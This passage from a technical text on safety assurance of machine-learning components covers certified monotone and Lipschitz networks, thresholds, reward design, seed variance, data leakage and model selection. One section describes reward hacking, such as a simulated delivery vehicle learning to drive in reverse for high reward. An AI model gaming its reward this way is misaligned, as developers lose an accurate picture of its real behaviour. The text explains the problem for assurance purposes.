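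The model's structure guarantees the left-hand inequality, the engineers' check confirms the middle one, and the right-hand one holds because real stopping distance increases with speed. A finite number of checks therefore covers every speed, including those between test points.

Checking the model cell by cell forces it to be more cautious than necessary. With cells 5 m/s wide, it must predict at least 87.5 metres at 20 m/s, although 60 would be enough. Cells 1 m/s wide reduce this to 65.1 metres but require five times as many checks. Each further input multiplies the number of checks, so a plain grid with ten cells for each of six inputs needs a million.

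Gauffriau and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but gave too low a value in about 35% of 75,000 test cases. The guaranteed network had a typical error of 309. They also trained an ordinary network on values raised by 300. It had a similar typical error, 303, and never gave too low a value in testing, but nothing ruled out its doing so between the test points. They considered the guaranteed network's results acceptable for the aircraft, which would take a certain action less often but only when it was safe.

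Developers can easily get the structure wrong in two ways. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, note that some teams only add a penalty during training whenever the output moves the wrong way. This enforces monotonicity only around the training examples, so it is no longer guaranteed. The second mistake is to combine non-negative weights with ReLU, the most common activation function. The network can then represent only convex functions, whose slope never falls. Stopping distance is convex in speed, but the effect of rain might level off once the road is soaked, which such a network could not learn. Sartor and colleagues remove this limit by alternating ReLU with its mirror image.

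The more recent *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies monotone networks to whole systems. It trains a network as a barrier certificate, a function that is low at the system's starting states and high at its unsafe ones. The system's motion can never push the function's value past a set level in between. When the system is also monotone, as many traffic networks are, the method only has to check the boundaries of finitely many cells. The paper certifies a simulated traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. The proof depends on the real system being monotone, which engineers usually have to argue from physics.

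None of this helps much with a stop-sign detector, since no pixel should always push the answer in one direction. For images, developers can instead limit how fast the output changes. A network F is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the bars measure distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build the limit in: if each layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. When a classifier's best score beats the runner-up by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter its answer. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built such networks to label every pixel of a street scene. They could compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy under small changes in less than a tenth of a second per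 image, fast enough for use while driving.

As Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The changes it covers can also be tiny. Suppose the margin is 0.7, L is 1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The answer is then stable for changes up to a distance of about 0.5. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers. Thin fog that raised each of them by 0.1 would move the image a distance of 177, more than 350 times the certified distance. The stop-sign team could use such a certificate for faint camera noise, but would still need foggy images to test the fog requirement.

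## Setting hyperparameters and the training objective

G4.6, the claim that the model's parameters are appropriate, could cover four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Item | Where its value comes from | Stop-sign example | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | Training calculates them | The millions of numbers inside YOLO | Tests of the finished model |
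| Hyperparameters | Developers or an automated search pick them | Learning rate, number of passes through the data | Results from models trained with other values |
| Decision threshold | Developers set it, usually after training | The confidence score above which the detector reports a sign | Counts of missed and false signs at several thresholds |
| Training objective | Developers write it before training | How much a missed sign costs compared with a false one | A link from each term to a hazard, and tests of its effect |

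In their practical guidance, Ashmore and colleagues distinguish between the weights, hyperparameters and objective, and expect the objective to reflect the requirements for the model. The AMLAS learning pattern has no separate claim for the objective or the threshold, so a team has to cover them under G4.6 or G4.7.

### Thresholds

A detector gives each possible sign a confidence score between 0 and 1, and developers choose the threshold score at which it reports a sign. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed signs and more false detections, without changing the model's weights.

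Developers can derive a threshold from the harm that each error does. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a sign is present, a missed sign does harm m and a false report does harm f. Reporting the sign risks an expected harm of (1 − p)·f, and ignoring it risks p·m. The detector should therefore report the sign when

p > f / (f + m)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false report, the threshold is 0.2. A neural network's scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the team would also have to check that about one in five detections scored at 0.2 is a real sign.

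Hawkins and colleagues give a sample log entry in which developers set the threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a limit. A reviewer can check this entry because it specifies the type of error, the limit and the data set. It should also state how many signs the model misses at that threshold.

### Early stopping, regularisation and automated search

Hyperparameters are harder to connect with a hazard. In another sample entry from Hawkins and colleagues, developers avoid overfitting by stopping training early, once the loss has stayed within a small margin for 10 iterations. It is unclear which loss they measured. A flat loss on the training examples shows only that training has settled. Suppose the training loss after three passes is 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, while the loss on the validation data is 0.35, 0.22 and 0.28. The developers should keep the weights from the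 second pass, because after that the model improved only on examples it had already seen.

A validation loss is an average over all the validation images. If most of them show clear weather, the loss may level off while the detector is still improving in fog, or after its performance in fog has started to get worse. To justify the stopping point on safety grounds, the stop-sign team would plot missed signs in fog separately.

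In regularisation, developers add a penalty for complexity to the loss:

L_total(θ) = L(θ) + λ·R(θ)

The penalty R is often the sum of the squared weights, and the hyperparameter λ sets its strength. Hawkins and colleagues suggest penalising the number of neurons to "ensure" the simplest model that meets the safety requirements, but a penalty only encourages simplicity, which is not itself a safety requirement. If λ is too high, the model may stop fitting rare cases, such as damaged signs. A useful justification for the choice of λ would therefore show how many signs of each kind the detector missed at several values.

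Developers can also use a search program to tune hyperparameters, which trains many models with different settings and keeps the best. Ashmore and colleagues list this method alongside the default values in software libraries, published recommendations and trial and error, and note that there is no consensus on how to tune. A search makes record-keeping easier, but it selects settings by whatever score the developers gave it. If that score is mean average precision, the search could select a detector whose accurate boxes offset its missed signs. Developers should explain in the log why the score follows from the requirements, and record the ranges of values and the number of runs. If the best value lay at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow.

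### Rewards and reward hacking

The training objective has the clearest link to safety because developers use it to specify which outcomes are bad and how bad they are. This is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning.

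Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in any of eight unsafe zones. It has three safety requirements. It must arrive before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of missions. At each step t, the agent receives the reward

R_t = k·(d_{t−1} − d_t) − c_t

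where d_t is the distance to the goal, k is a constant, and the cost c_t is 0.1 in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. (The paper prints the two costs as negative numbers and then subtracts them, which taken literally would reward collisions. The text makes it clear that they are penalties.)

When the rewards for progress are added up over a journey of T steps, the intermediate distances cancel:

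k·(d₀ − d₁) + k·(d₁ − d₂) + … + k·(d_{T−1} − d_T) = k·(d₀ − d_T)

One strength of this design is that a vehicle gains nothing by driving back and forth, because moving away from its destination cancels the reward for moving toward it. But apart from any discount on later rewards, the total does not depend on how long the journey takes. A vehicle that arrives after 300 steps receives as much reward for progress as one that arrives after 100, even though its energy lasts only 250 steps.

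The 20-step limit is also missing from the reward. The penalty for the twenty-first step in an unsafe zone is 0.1, the same as for the first, and 100 such steps carry the same total penalty as one collision. Imrie and colleagues do not derive this ratio from the hazards. The trained vehicle passed its internal tests, but it averaged more than 23 steps in unsafe zones in verification runs that began near the obstacle.

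An agent may also earn a high reward through behaviour that its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The reward does not discourage this because it depends only on the distance to the goal. They want developers to record the reward function in the log, and they allow candidates trained with different rewards. They also want the verification team to check more than the reward, since a high total shows only that the agent behaved in ways that score well under the reward function.

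Supervised learning has a similar problem. If only 1% of frames contain a stop sign, a detector that never reports one is right in 99% of frames, so it scores nearly perfectly when developers train for accuracy alone.

### Objectives for sepsis treatment

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) derived part of a training objective from a hazard and measured the result. Their agent recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor makes an initial recommendation before seeing the agent's, and then makes the final decision.

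Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined this workflow for ways it could harm a patient. One hazard was a sudden change between consecutive vasopressor doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes. Five lay in the model's design or training (its input features, reward, cost function, hyperparameters and training data), and the team wrote a requirement for each.

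The requirements were that the cost function, which training minimises, should penalise hazardous behaviour, and that the hyperparameters should be optimised on the validation data. The second requirement could apply to any model, whatever the hazard.

The team first trained an agent closely based on one published by other researchers. It then counted the test patients whose dose would change in a single step by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

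| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual decisions | 60 (3%) |
| Original agent | 756 (35%) |
| Modified agent | 170 (8%) |

For the modified agent, the team added an input giving the change from the previous dose, and a penalty to the cost function:

λ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the change in dose that the agent recommends. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and increases for larger changes.

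This is much stronger support for G4.6 than a record of careful tuning. A reviewer can follow the argument from the danger to the patient, through a term in the objective, to a count of sudden changes on patients not used in training. However, the team made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Jia and colleagues also judged that the modified agent met the requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", although it still produced nearly three times as many as the clinicians did.

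The limit of 0.75 also misses some large dose changes. The agent chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0 to 0.786 incurs the penalty, but a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted. An agent could therefore lower its count by replacing some dangerous jumps with others almost as large. An earlier report by the same group, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), provides better evidence. It plots the largest change for every test patient and shows a clear overall reduction. It also estimates that the modified agent would earn less reward than the original, though more than the clinicians, so making the agent safer may have reduced its performance.

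Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to another sepsis agent, the AI Clinician, and retrained it with a changed reward. They defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They settled on a penalty of 30 points for each by trial and error, which was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, while the original agent recommended 20,079 and the retrained agent 18,929.

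The retrained agent therefore made only about 6% fewer unsafe recommendations than the original, even though the penalty targeted those decisions. This shows that an objective can be clearly linked to a hazard and still have little effect on it. The counts also come from the training data, so they show that the agent responded to the penalty but not that it would behave as well with new patients.

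### Models that differ only by chance

Jia and colleagues report figures for one modified agent. If they had trained it again with different random starting weights, they would have got a different agent, perhaps with more or fewer sudden changes in dose. The starting weights and the order of the examples usually depend on a seed, a number that initializes the random number generator and that developers normally choose arbitrarily.

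D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such arbitrary choices can matter a great deal. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Those models may behave very differently in new conditions.

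One of their examples uses the standard model of an epidemic instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this growth rate, so β = 1.3 with D = 1 fits them as well as β = 0.4 with D = 10, since both give a rate of 0.3 per day. But in the model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second. A program that fits β and D to the early data will find one pair or another depending on its starting values.

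D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies were practically indistinguishable on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour that ordinary test data does not cover. When they heavily pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. When they strongly changed the brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy under these changes.

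The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting point for the last phase of training. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was expected because only 287 images came from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the test set, but chance alone was unlikely to explain it (p = 0.007). For two of the models, a given risk score meant nearly the same thing on all four familiar cameras but not on the new one. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

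In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found the same problem in a property that engineers try to prove. They trained ten small networks with different seeds to read handwritten digits. For 100 images per network, they used a program that tries to prove that no change below a set size can alter the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. At the size of change where the networks differed most, the program succeeded for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

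Part of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The program also had only five minutes per image, and a proof attempt that runs out of time does not mean that the answer is unstable. Even so, developers who looked only at accuracy would not have known that the networks differed so much.

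Margins of error calculated from a test set do not cover this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed made a fine-tuned language model's results vary about twice as much between training runs as the usual error bar suggests. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, two seeds of one model succeeded at almost the same rate (98 of 150 trials and 32 of 50), but with another type of model, the seed affected whether the arm started moving at all. Because the seed's effect differs between models, developers have to measure it for their own model.

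### What a description of training can support

A log of the network, the data, the objective and every hyperparameter would fit all 50 copies of ResNet-50, including those that performed best and worst on pixelated images. When a log fits both safe and unsafe models, developers cannot tell from it alone which kind they have. Adding the seed would identify a single model, at least on hardware that repeats its calculations exactly, but nobody can tell from the seed's value whether that model is safe.

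A description of training can still change our estimate of how likely a model is to be safe. If the stop-sign team trained 50 detectors and 45 of them met the fog requirement, another detector from the same procedure would probably meet it too. The evidence for this would be the 50 test results, and testing the new detector would be more informative.

Some training procedures guarantee a property for every random seed, such as keeping weights non-negative to make a network monotone. Adding a penalty to the objective or choosing a good learning rate does not guarantee a property in this way.

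### Narrowing the range of models

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the application's needs. For a stop-sign detector, the team could compare results at different distances, test on images from a new camera, or add fog to a scene and check that the detector still finds the same sign. The researchers found that models that did well on one stress test often did no better than other models on a different one, so the team would need a test for every condition in its requirements. The results would be evidence about the finished detector, and the argument would depend less on G4.6.

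Training several models and comparing them shows how much the outcome depends on chance, but a few runs provide little evidence. If a fraction q of all possible runs would produce a detector that fails in fog, the chance that ten runs all pass is (1 − q)¹⁰. This is about 5% when q is 0.26, so after ten passes the team could not confidently rule out a failure rate of one in four. Ruling out a rate of one in 20 to the same standard would take 59 runs, all of which pass. D'Amour and colleagues add that changing only the seed understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices.

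The team could also keep the best of its models. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a hyperparameter to tune, and that a seed that does well on some data may not do well on other data. They split their 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For handwritten digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for pictures of frost on Mars it fell as low as 0.311. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of 25 seeds of an image generator, found that tuning one setting separately for each model changed which seeds ranked best. A safety case is about one particular model, so choosing the best is reasonable as long as the team finishes tuning before choosing and then confirms the choice on fresh data.

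An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, which evens out some of their quirks. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging may not beat carefully choosing one model, because some models in the ensemble may perform poorly in new conditions. Disagreement within an ensemble can still serve as a warning. Pairs of their ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images but on 51% of photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings and positions. A car could slow down when its detectors disagree, but it would have to run several networks at once. This would not help if every model learned the same misleading pattern from the data, as with the hospital name on the X-rays, because the models would then agree on the wrong answer.

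Developers can also add constraints that rule out some unwanted models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The versions relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered, both of which partly reflect hospital routine. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time information predicted just as well on ordinary test data. The researchers expect that when many models fit the data equally well, developers can often exclude the undesirable ones without losing accuracy.

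A constraint can still have less effect than its designers hoped, and its effect may vary with the seed. The team could check this for the sepsis agent by training several agents with the dose penalty and several without it, giving them all the new input, and comparing how many patients have sudden changes in dose.

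## Using development data without contaminating the tests

Developers choose thresholds, stopping points and penalties by scoring trial models on data kept out of training. These scores are misleading if information from that data has reached the model anyway. G4.2, the only claim in the learning argument about the finished model, depends entirely on such scores.

### Training, validation and cross-validation

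Developers train on one part of the development data and compare settings on the other, the validation data. The SMIRK group trained on about 80% and used the remaining 27,843 images to set the detector's decision threshold. They chose 0.448 because the detector made one false detection per thousand images at that threshold.

The winning setting's validation score is usually too high. When several settings are about equally good, the one with the best score often got it by chance on those particular images. Developers therefore need internal test data, which Hawkins and colleagues say "shall not have been used" in creating a candidate. Developers break this rule if they use the test images to train the model, set the threshold or decide when to stop training.

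Cross-validation, in which each slice of the development data takes a turn as the validation data, makes better use of a small data set. With five slices, called folds, developers train five models, each on four of the folds. For k folds, the result is the average of the scores:

CV = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k

The average score covers every example in the folds, and each model is scored only on examples it was not trained on. The internal test data stays outside all the folds.

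The cross-validation average describes a training procedure, not a particular model. Developers normally discard the five models and train a final one on all the development data. In an AMLAS safety case, the average is therefore process evidence that could support G4.7, and the final model still needs its own test. If developers also use the folds to pick settings, the best average is partly due to luck, like the best validation score. Developers usually address this with nested cross-validation, picking settings using only the four training folds and then scoring the result on the fifth.

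The five scores can also give a false sense of precision. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the scores are not independent. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the usual 95% confidence intervals with scores on large separate samples from about 1,800 data sets. Only 55% of the intervals contained the corresponding score.

### Near-twins in video

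Data leakage occurs when information from test data reaches model development. A careless split of video data is enough to cause it, even if nobody copies test images into the training set.

SMIRK's simulator recorded ten images a second from a stationary car, so a pedestrian walking at one metre per second moved only 10 centimetres between images, against an unchanging background. If the group had randomly assigned individual frames, 80% to training and 20% to validation, the frames just before and after a validation frame would both have been in the validation set only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of validation frames would have had at least one nearly identical frame in the training set.

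A much smaller overlap can be enough to carry a model past its target. Suppose that 30% of validation frames have near-twins in training and the model always classifies these correctly, while its true accuracy on new frames is 90%. The measured accuracy is then

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 90% = 93%

which would just pass a 93% requirement like SMIRK's. The model really makes errors on 10% of new frames, but the test shows only 7%. The size of the effect depends on how well the model has memorised its training frames. If it got 96% of the twins right, the measured accuracy would be 91.8%, and the model would fail.

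In *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026) measured the effect with YOLO detectors. One of their data sets contains 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. After a random split, a small detector had a mean average precision of 38.0 out of 100 on the validation data but only 29.1 on the test data. When the researchers instead grouped similar images and kept each group on one side of the split, the validation score fell to 30.6, while the test score was 29.2. The new split removed most of the exaggeration in the validation score and hardly changed the detector's performance on the test data.

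A gap between validation and test scores can have causes other than leakage. For the wheat photographs, the random split gave scores of 80.0 on validation images and 61.5 on test images, but the test images came from different parts of the world. Even the careful split left a gap of 7.5 points.

Leakage can also make the model itself worse. On blood-cell images, the detector scored 85.6 on test data after a random split and 87.5 after the careful one. Patil and colleagues blame early stopping, which ended training too soon because it relied on the inflated validation score.

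The standard remedy is to keep all the frames of a recording in the same split. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence. *FLINT* (2026), a study of off-road driving, splits its data by run for the same reason.

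Others still split data within recordings. According to *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026), most earlier work on a standard set of tracking videos trained on the first half of each video and validated on the second, so the same people and scenes could appear in both. *DrivIng* (2026) cuts each drive into 50 pieces and divides every piece among training, validation and test data, so all three sets cover motorways, suburbs and city streets. But a good test score then shows only that a detector works on drives that also supplied its training images.

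Keeping recordings whole can reveal how little independent data a team has. To show with 95% confidence that the average share of wrong detections is below 1%, Patel and Jung calculate that a team needs at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299

independent recordings, even if none of them contains a wrong detection. Their larger data set had 6,019 validation frames, but these came from only 150 recordings, and just 68 of those were available for choosing a threshold.

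### How SMIRK divided its data

Borg and colleagues kept the frames of each video sequence together when they split SMIRK's development data. They also reserved different pedestrian figures and simple shapes for each of the three data sets. The shapes, which stand in for harmless objects, were cylinders in the development data, spheres and cones in the internal test data, and cubes and pyramids in the verification data. The group did this because the simulated scenes offered so little other variety. A detector that had merely memorised the businessman in its training images would not do better in the internal tests as a result.

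The separation has limits, which outsiders can see because the group published how it generated and used its data. Each figure followed the same 616 scripted routes, so the internal tests show whether the detector can handle a new figure but not a new route. Only 0.23% of the development images contain a shape, always a cylinder, so the validation data was a poor guide to how often a threshold of 0.448 would let the detector mistake a cone for a person. In four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios for testing the whole braking system, the pedestrian is the businessman from the training data, so those four are weaker evidence about unfamiliar people.

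### Preprocessing, unavailable inputs and tuning

Developers often calculate values from the data before training. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from records in which many blood pressure readings are missing. The developers estimate each missing reading from the patient's age, using a formula they fitted to the training set alone. If they had fitted it to all the records, the test patients' readings would have influenced the model's inputs.

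Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of such mistakes in 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets. Each compared the AUC of a model from a clean procedure with that of a model from a leaky one. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Leaky step | Average change in AUC, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, using all the data | +2.4 |
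| Choosing the most predictive inputs, using all the data | +1.9 |
| Adding copies of 20% of the test records to the training data | +1.5 |
| Scaling the inputs, using all the data | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with the median, using all the data | −0.1 |

The first two steps do more damage because they use the labels. Suppose developers replace a hospital's name with the share of its patients who died. If the hospital has only two patients in the data and one is in the test set, that patient's outcome determines half of the figure. In Sharma's experiments, this kind of leak added 5.9 points when each category had about two records but only 0.6 when it had fifty.

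Roth likewise found almost no effect from scaling, across 2,047 data sets. Both studies used tabular data and conventional models, so their figures may not apply to neural networks and images. Their shared rule still applies, which is to split the data first and then fit every preprocessing step on the training part alone.

Leakage can also mislead developers about which type of model to choose. In Sharma's comparisons, copied test records raised the scores of random forests by 2.6 points but those of logistic regression, a much simpler method, by only 0.7. A team with duplicates in its data could choose a random forest because memorised records raised its score, and then record the choice as evidence for G4.5.

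Carefully separating training data from test data does not protect against an input that will be missing when the model is in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. The prescription reveals the diagnosis in both the training and test data, but a new patient awaiting diagnosis would not have one. Similarly, a simulator can supply the exact distance to a pedestrian, which a real car has to estimate. To find such faults, developers have to check when each input becomes available and where it comes from.

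The last route to contamination is tuning on the test data. When Roth chose the best of ten configurations by their test scores, its AUC was on average 0.04 higher than that of a configuration picked at random. Some of that gain was real, because some configurations were better than others. Choosing the best of ten random seeds in the same way added about 0.14 with 50 records but only 0.005 with 10,000, since luck matters less in a larger test. Even a clean test set gradually becomes less useful if developers keep using it to choose between candidates.

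### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage affected at least 294 papers. Their latest count, dated May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. They suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. The count is weak evidence of how common leakage is overall, since it comes from reviews that reported problems. Among the reviews listed with the number of papers examined, the share of papers with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

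The two researchers also re-examined work on predicting civil wars. Of 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. They checked each paper and its code, and reanalysed the data wherever they found an error. Four papers had errors, and they were the only four to report that complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had misused a data set with values already filled in, and the fourth had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three cases, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

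Filling in missing values did far more harm here than in Sharma's experiments, which filled randomly placed gaps with simple medians. A safety team therefore cannot assume that this kind of leakage is harmless.

All four papers had appeared in leading journals. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone.

### Recording how developers used the data

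Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they must argue that they kept training and test data apart, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represents the cases their claim is about. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. But researchers can fill it in wrongly, and a reviewer cannot check the answers without the code and data.

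Hawkins and colleagues ask the verification team to document how it prevented leakage, but they do not explicitly require the same for the internal test data. Developers could document this in the model development log by listing the recordings in each data set and attaching the preprocessing code.

Reviewers need such a record because leakage can be mistaken for good performance. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) notes that it tends to show up as unusually high accuracy. But a score of 93% against a target of 93% would not look unusual, and the detector might be right on only 90% of new frames, with the score raised by test frames that are near-twins of training frames. With a list of the frames in each part of the data, a reviewer could find the near-twins and reject the result.

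## Internal testing and selection among candidate models

Claim G4.2 is that the selected model meets its requirements on the internal test data. It covers only a fixed set of images or trials, and anyone can check it by comparing the model's scores with the targets. But the requirements apply to every stop sign the car will pass, so in justification J4.1 the developers must also argue that the test results will hold on the road.

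Hawkins and colleagues require developers to use measures that suit the requirements and to record whether the results are sufficient. They do not specify how far above its target a model must score or how many models a team may test. Both matter because a model can pass by luck, and testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will.

### How internal testing differs from verification

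Developers use internal tests to choose a model and to decide whether to keep working on it, whereas the independent verification team looks for cases where the chosen model fails. For the stop-sign detector, that team asks experts which scenes are hardest for human drivers and for earlier self-driving systems.

Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent scenes such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so internal and verification scores are not directly comparable. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog. If a tenth of the internal test images are foggy, it misses 2.8% overall. If half of the verification images are foggy, it misses 6%. The same detector would meet a 5% limit on the internal test set and exceed it on the verification set, even though neither test is faulty. Developers can avoid this by reporting the results for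 fog separately. In J4.1 they should also compare the mix of conditions in their test data with conditions on the roads where the car will drive.

### Choosing among candidates that pass

In the stop-sign example, the developers train many detectors, and several meet the limits on missed signs and false reports. Paterson and colleagues have the developers plot the two error rates against each other and pick a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one error rate without doing worse on the other.

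Suppose three detectors pass:

| Detector | Misses, in frames with a sign | False reports, in frames without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% |

A has lower error rates than C on both measures, so the team can discard C. The choice between A and B depends on how harmful each error is and how often it can occur. If one frame in 100 contains a sign, then over 10,000 frames B misses a sign in one fewer frame than A but makes about 40 more false reports. These counts depend on how often signs appear as well as on the error rates, so the team should record the frequency it assumed along with its choice.

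More requirements make the choice harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that sort objects into ten classes. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every class, but each is the most accurate for a different class. The best model for country roads may not be the best for a city, so justifying the choice requires specifying where the car will drive.

The fullest example is a model that uses eye scans to sort patients into four groups: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The model gives each patient a score for urgency, and a threshold determines who counts as urgent. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (the share of urgent patients flagged as urgent) and the false alarm rate (the share of other patients flagged as urgent). Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The developers mark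 one point on the curve as an acceptable balance between the two rates.

Eight specialists classified the same test cases, and each appears on the plot as a single point. If a specialist's point lies below the curve, some threshold would let the model catch more urgent patients than that specialist with no more false alarms. But the hospital will use only one threshold, so a fair comparison uses the model's results at that threshold. If the model has both a higher hit rate and a higher false alarm rate there, as it may, those rates alone do not show whether it is better than the specialist.

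The curve also treats all mistakes about urgent patients alike, although sending an urgent patient home for observation is worse than classing them as semi-urgent. Hawkins and colleagues therefore add a confusion matrix, which counts how often patients who belong in one group are placed in another. They conclude that the model outperforms one of the specialists at avoiding one such error, because it classed urgent patients as routine 13 times and the specialist did so 20 times.

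The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The model made the mistake on 13 patients and the specialist on 20. If they never made it on the same patient, two equally good readers would differ by at least seven about 30% of the time. Chance would be a much less likely explanation if all 13 of the model's mistakes were among the specialist's 20. The team would have to compare the cases one by one to see how many mistakes the two shared.

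In the example, the developers also choose a threshold from a curve drawn with test data. This fits poorly with the rule that internal test data must play no part in creating a candidate. They could set the threshold using validation data instead, as the SMIRK group did, or treat each threshold as a separate candidate.

### A pass by 0.2 percentage points

A reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed set of test examples, so Imrie and colleagues replace the internal test data with a test plan. Their simulated delivery vehicle attempts 1,000 missions with the goal, obstacle and unsafe zones placed at random. The verification team then runs 500 more random missions and 250 that begin 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also uses model checking, in which a program calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle.

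| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions ending in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues took the internal results as a sign that the vehicle met its requirements, and passed it on for verification. The usual 95% interval for the success rate is

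0.602 ± 1.96 · √(0.602 · 0.398 / 1000) = 0.602 ± 0.030

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 57% to 63%. A vehicle that succeeds on exactly 60% of missions would score this well in 46% of such tests. One that succeeds on only 58%, and so fails the requirement, would still reach 600 successes about 11% of the time.

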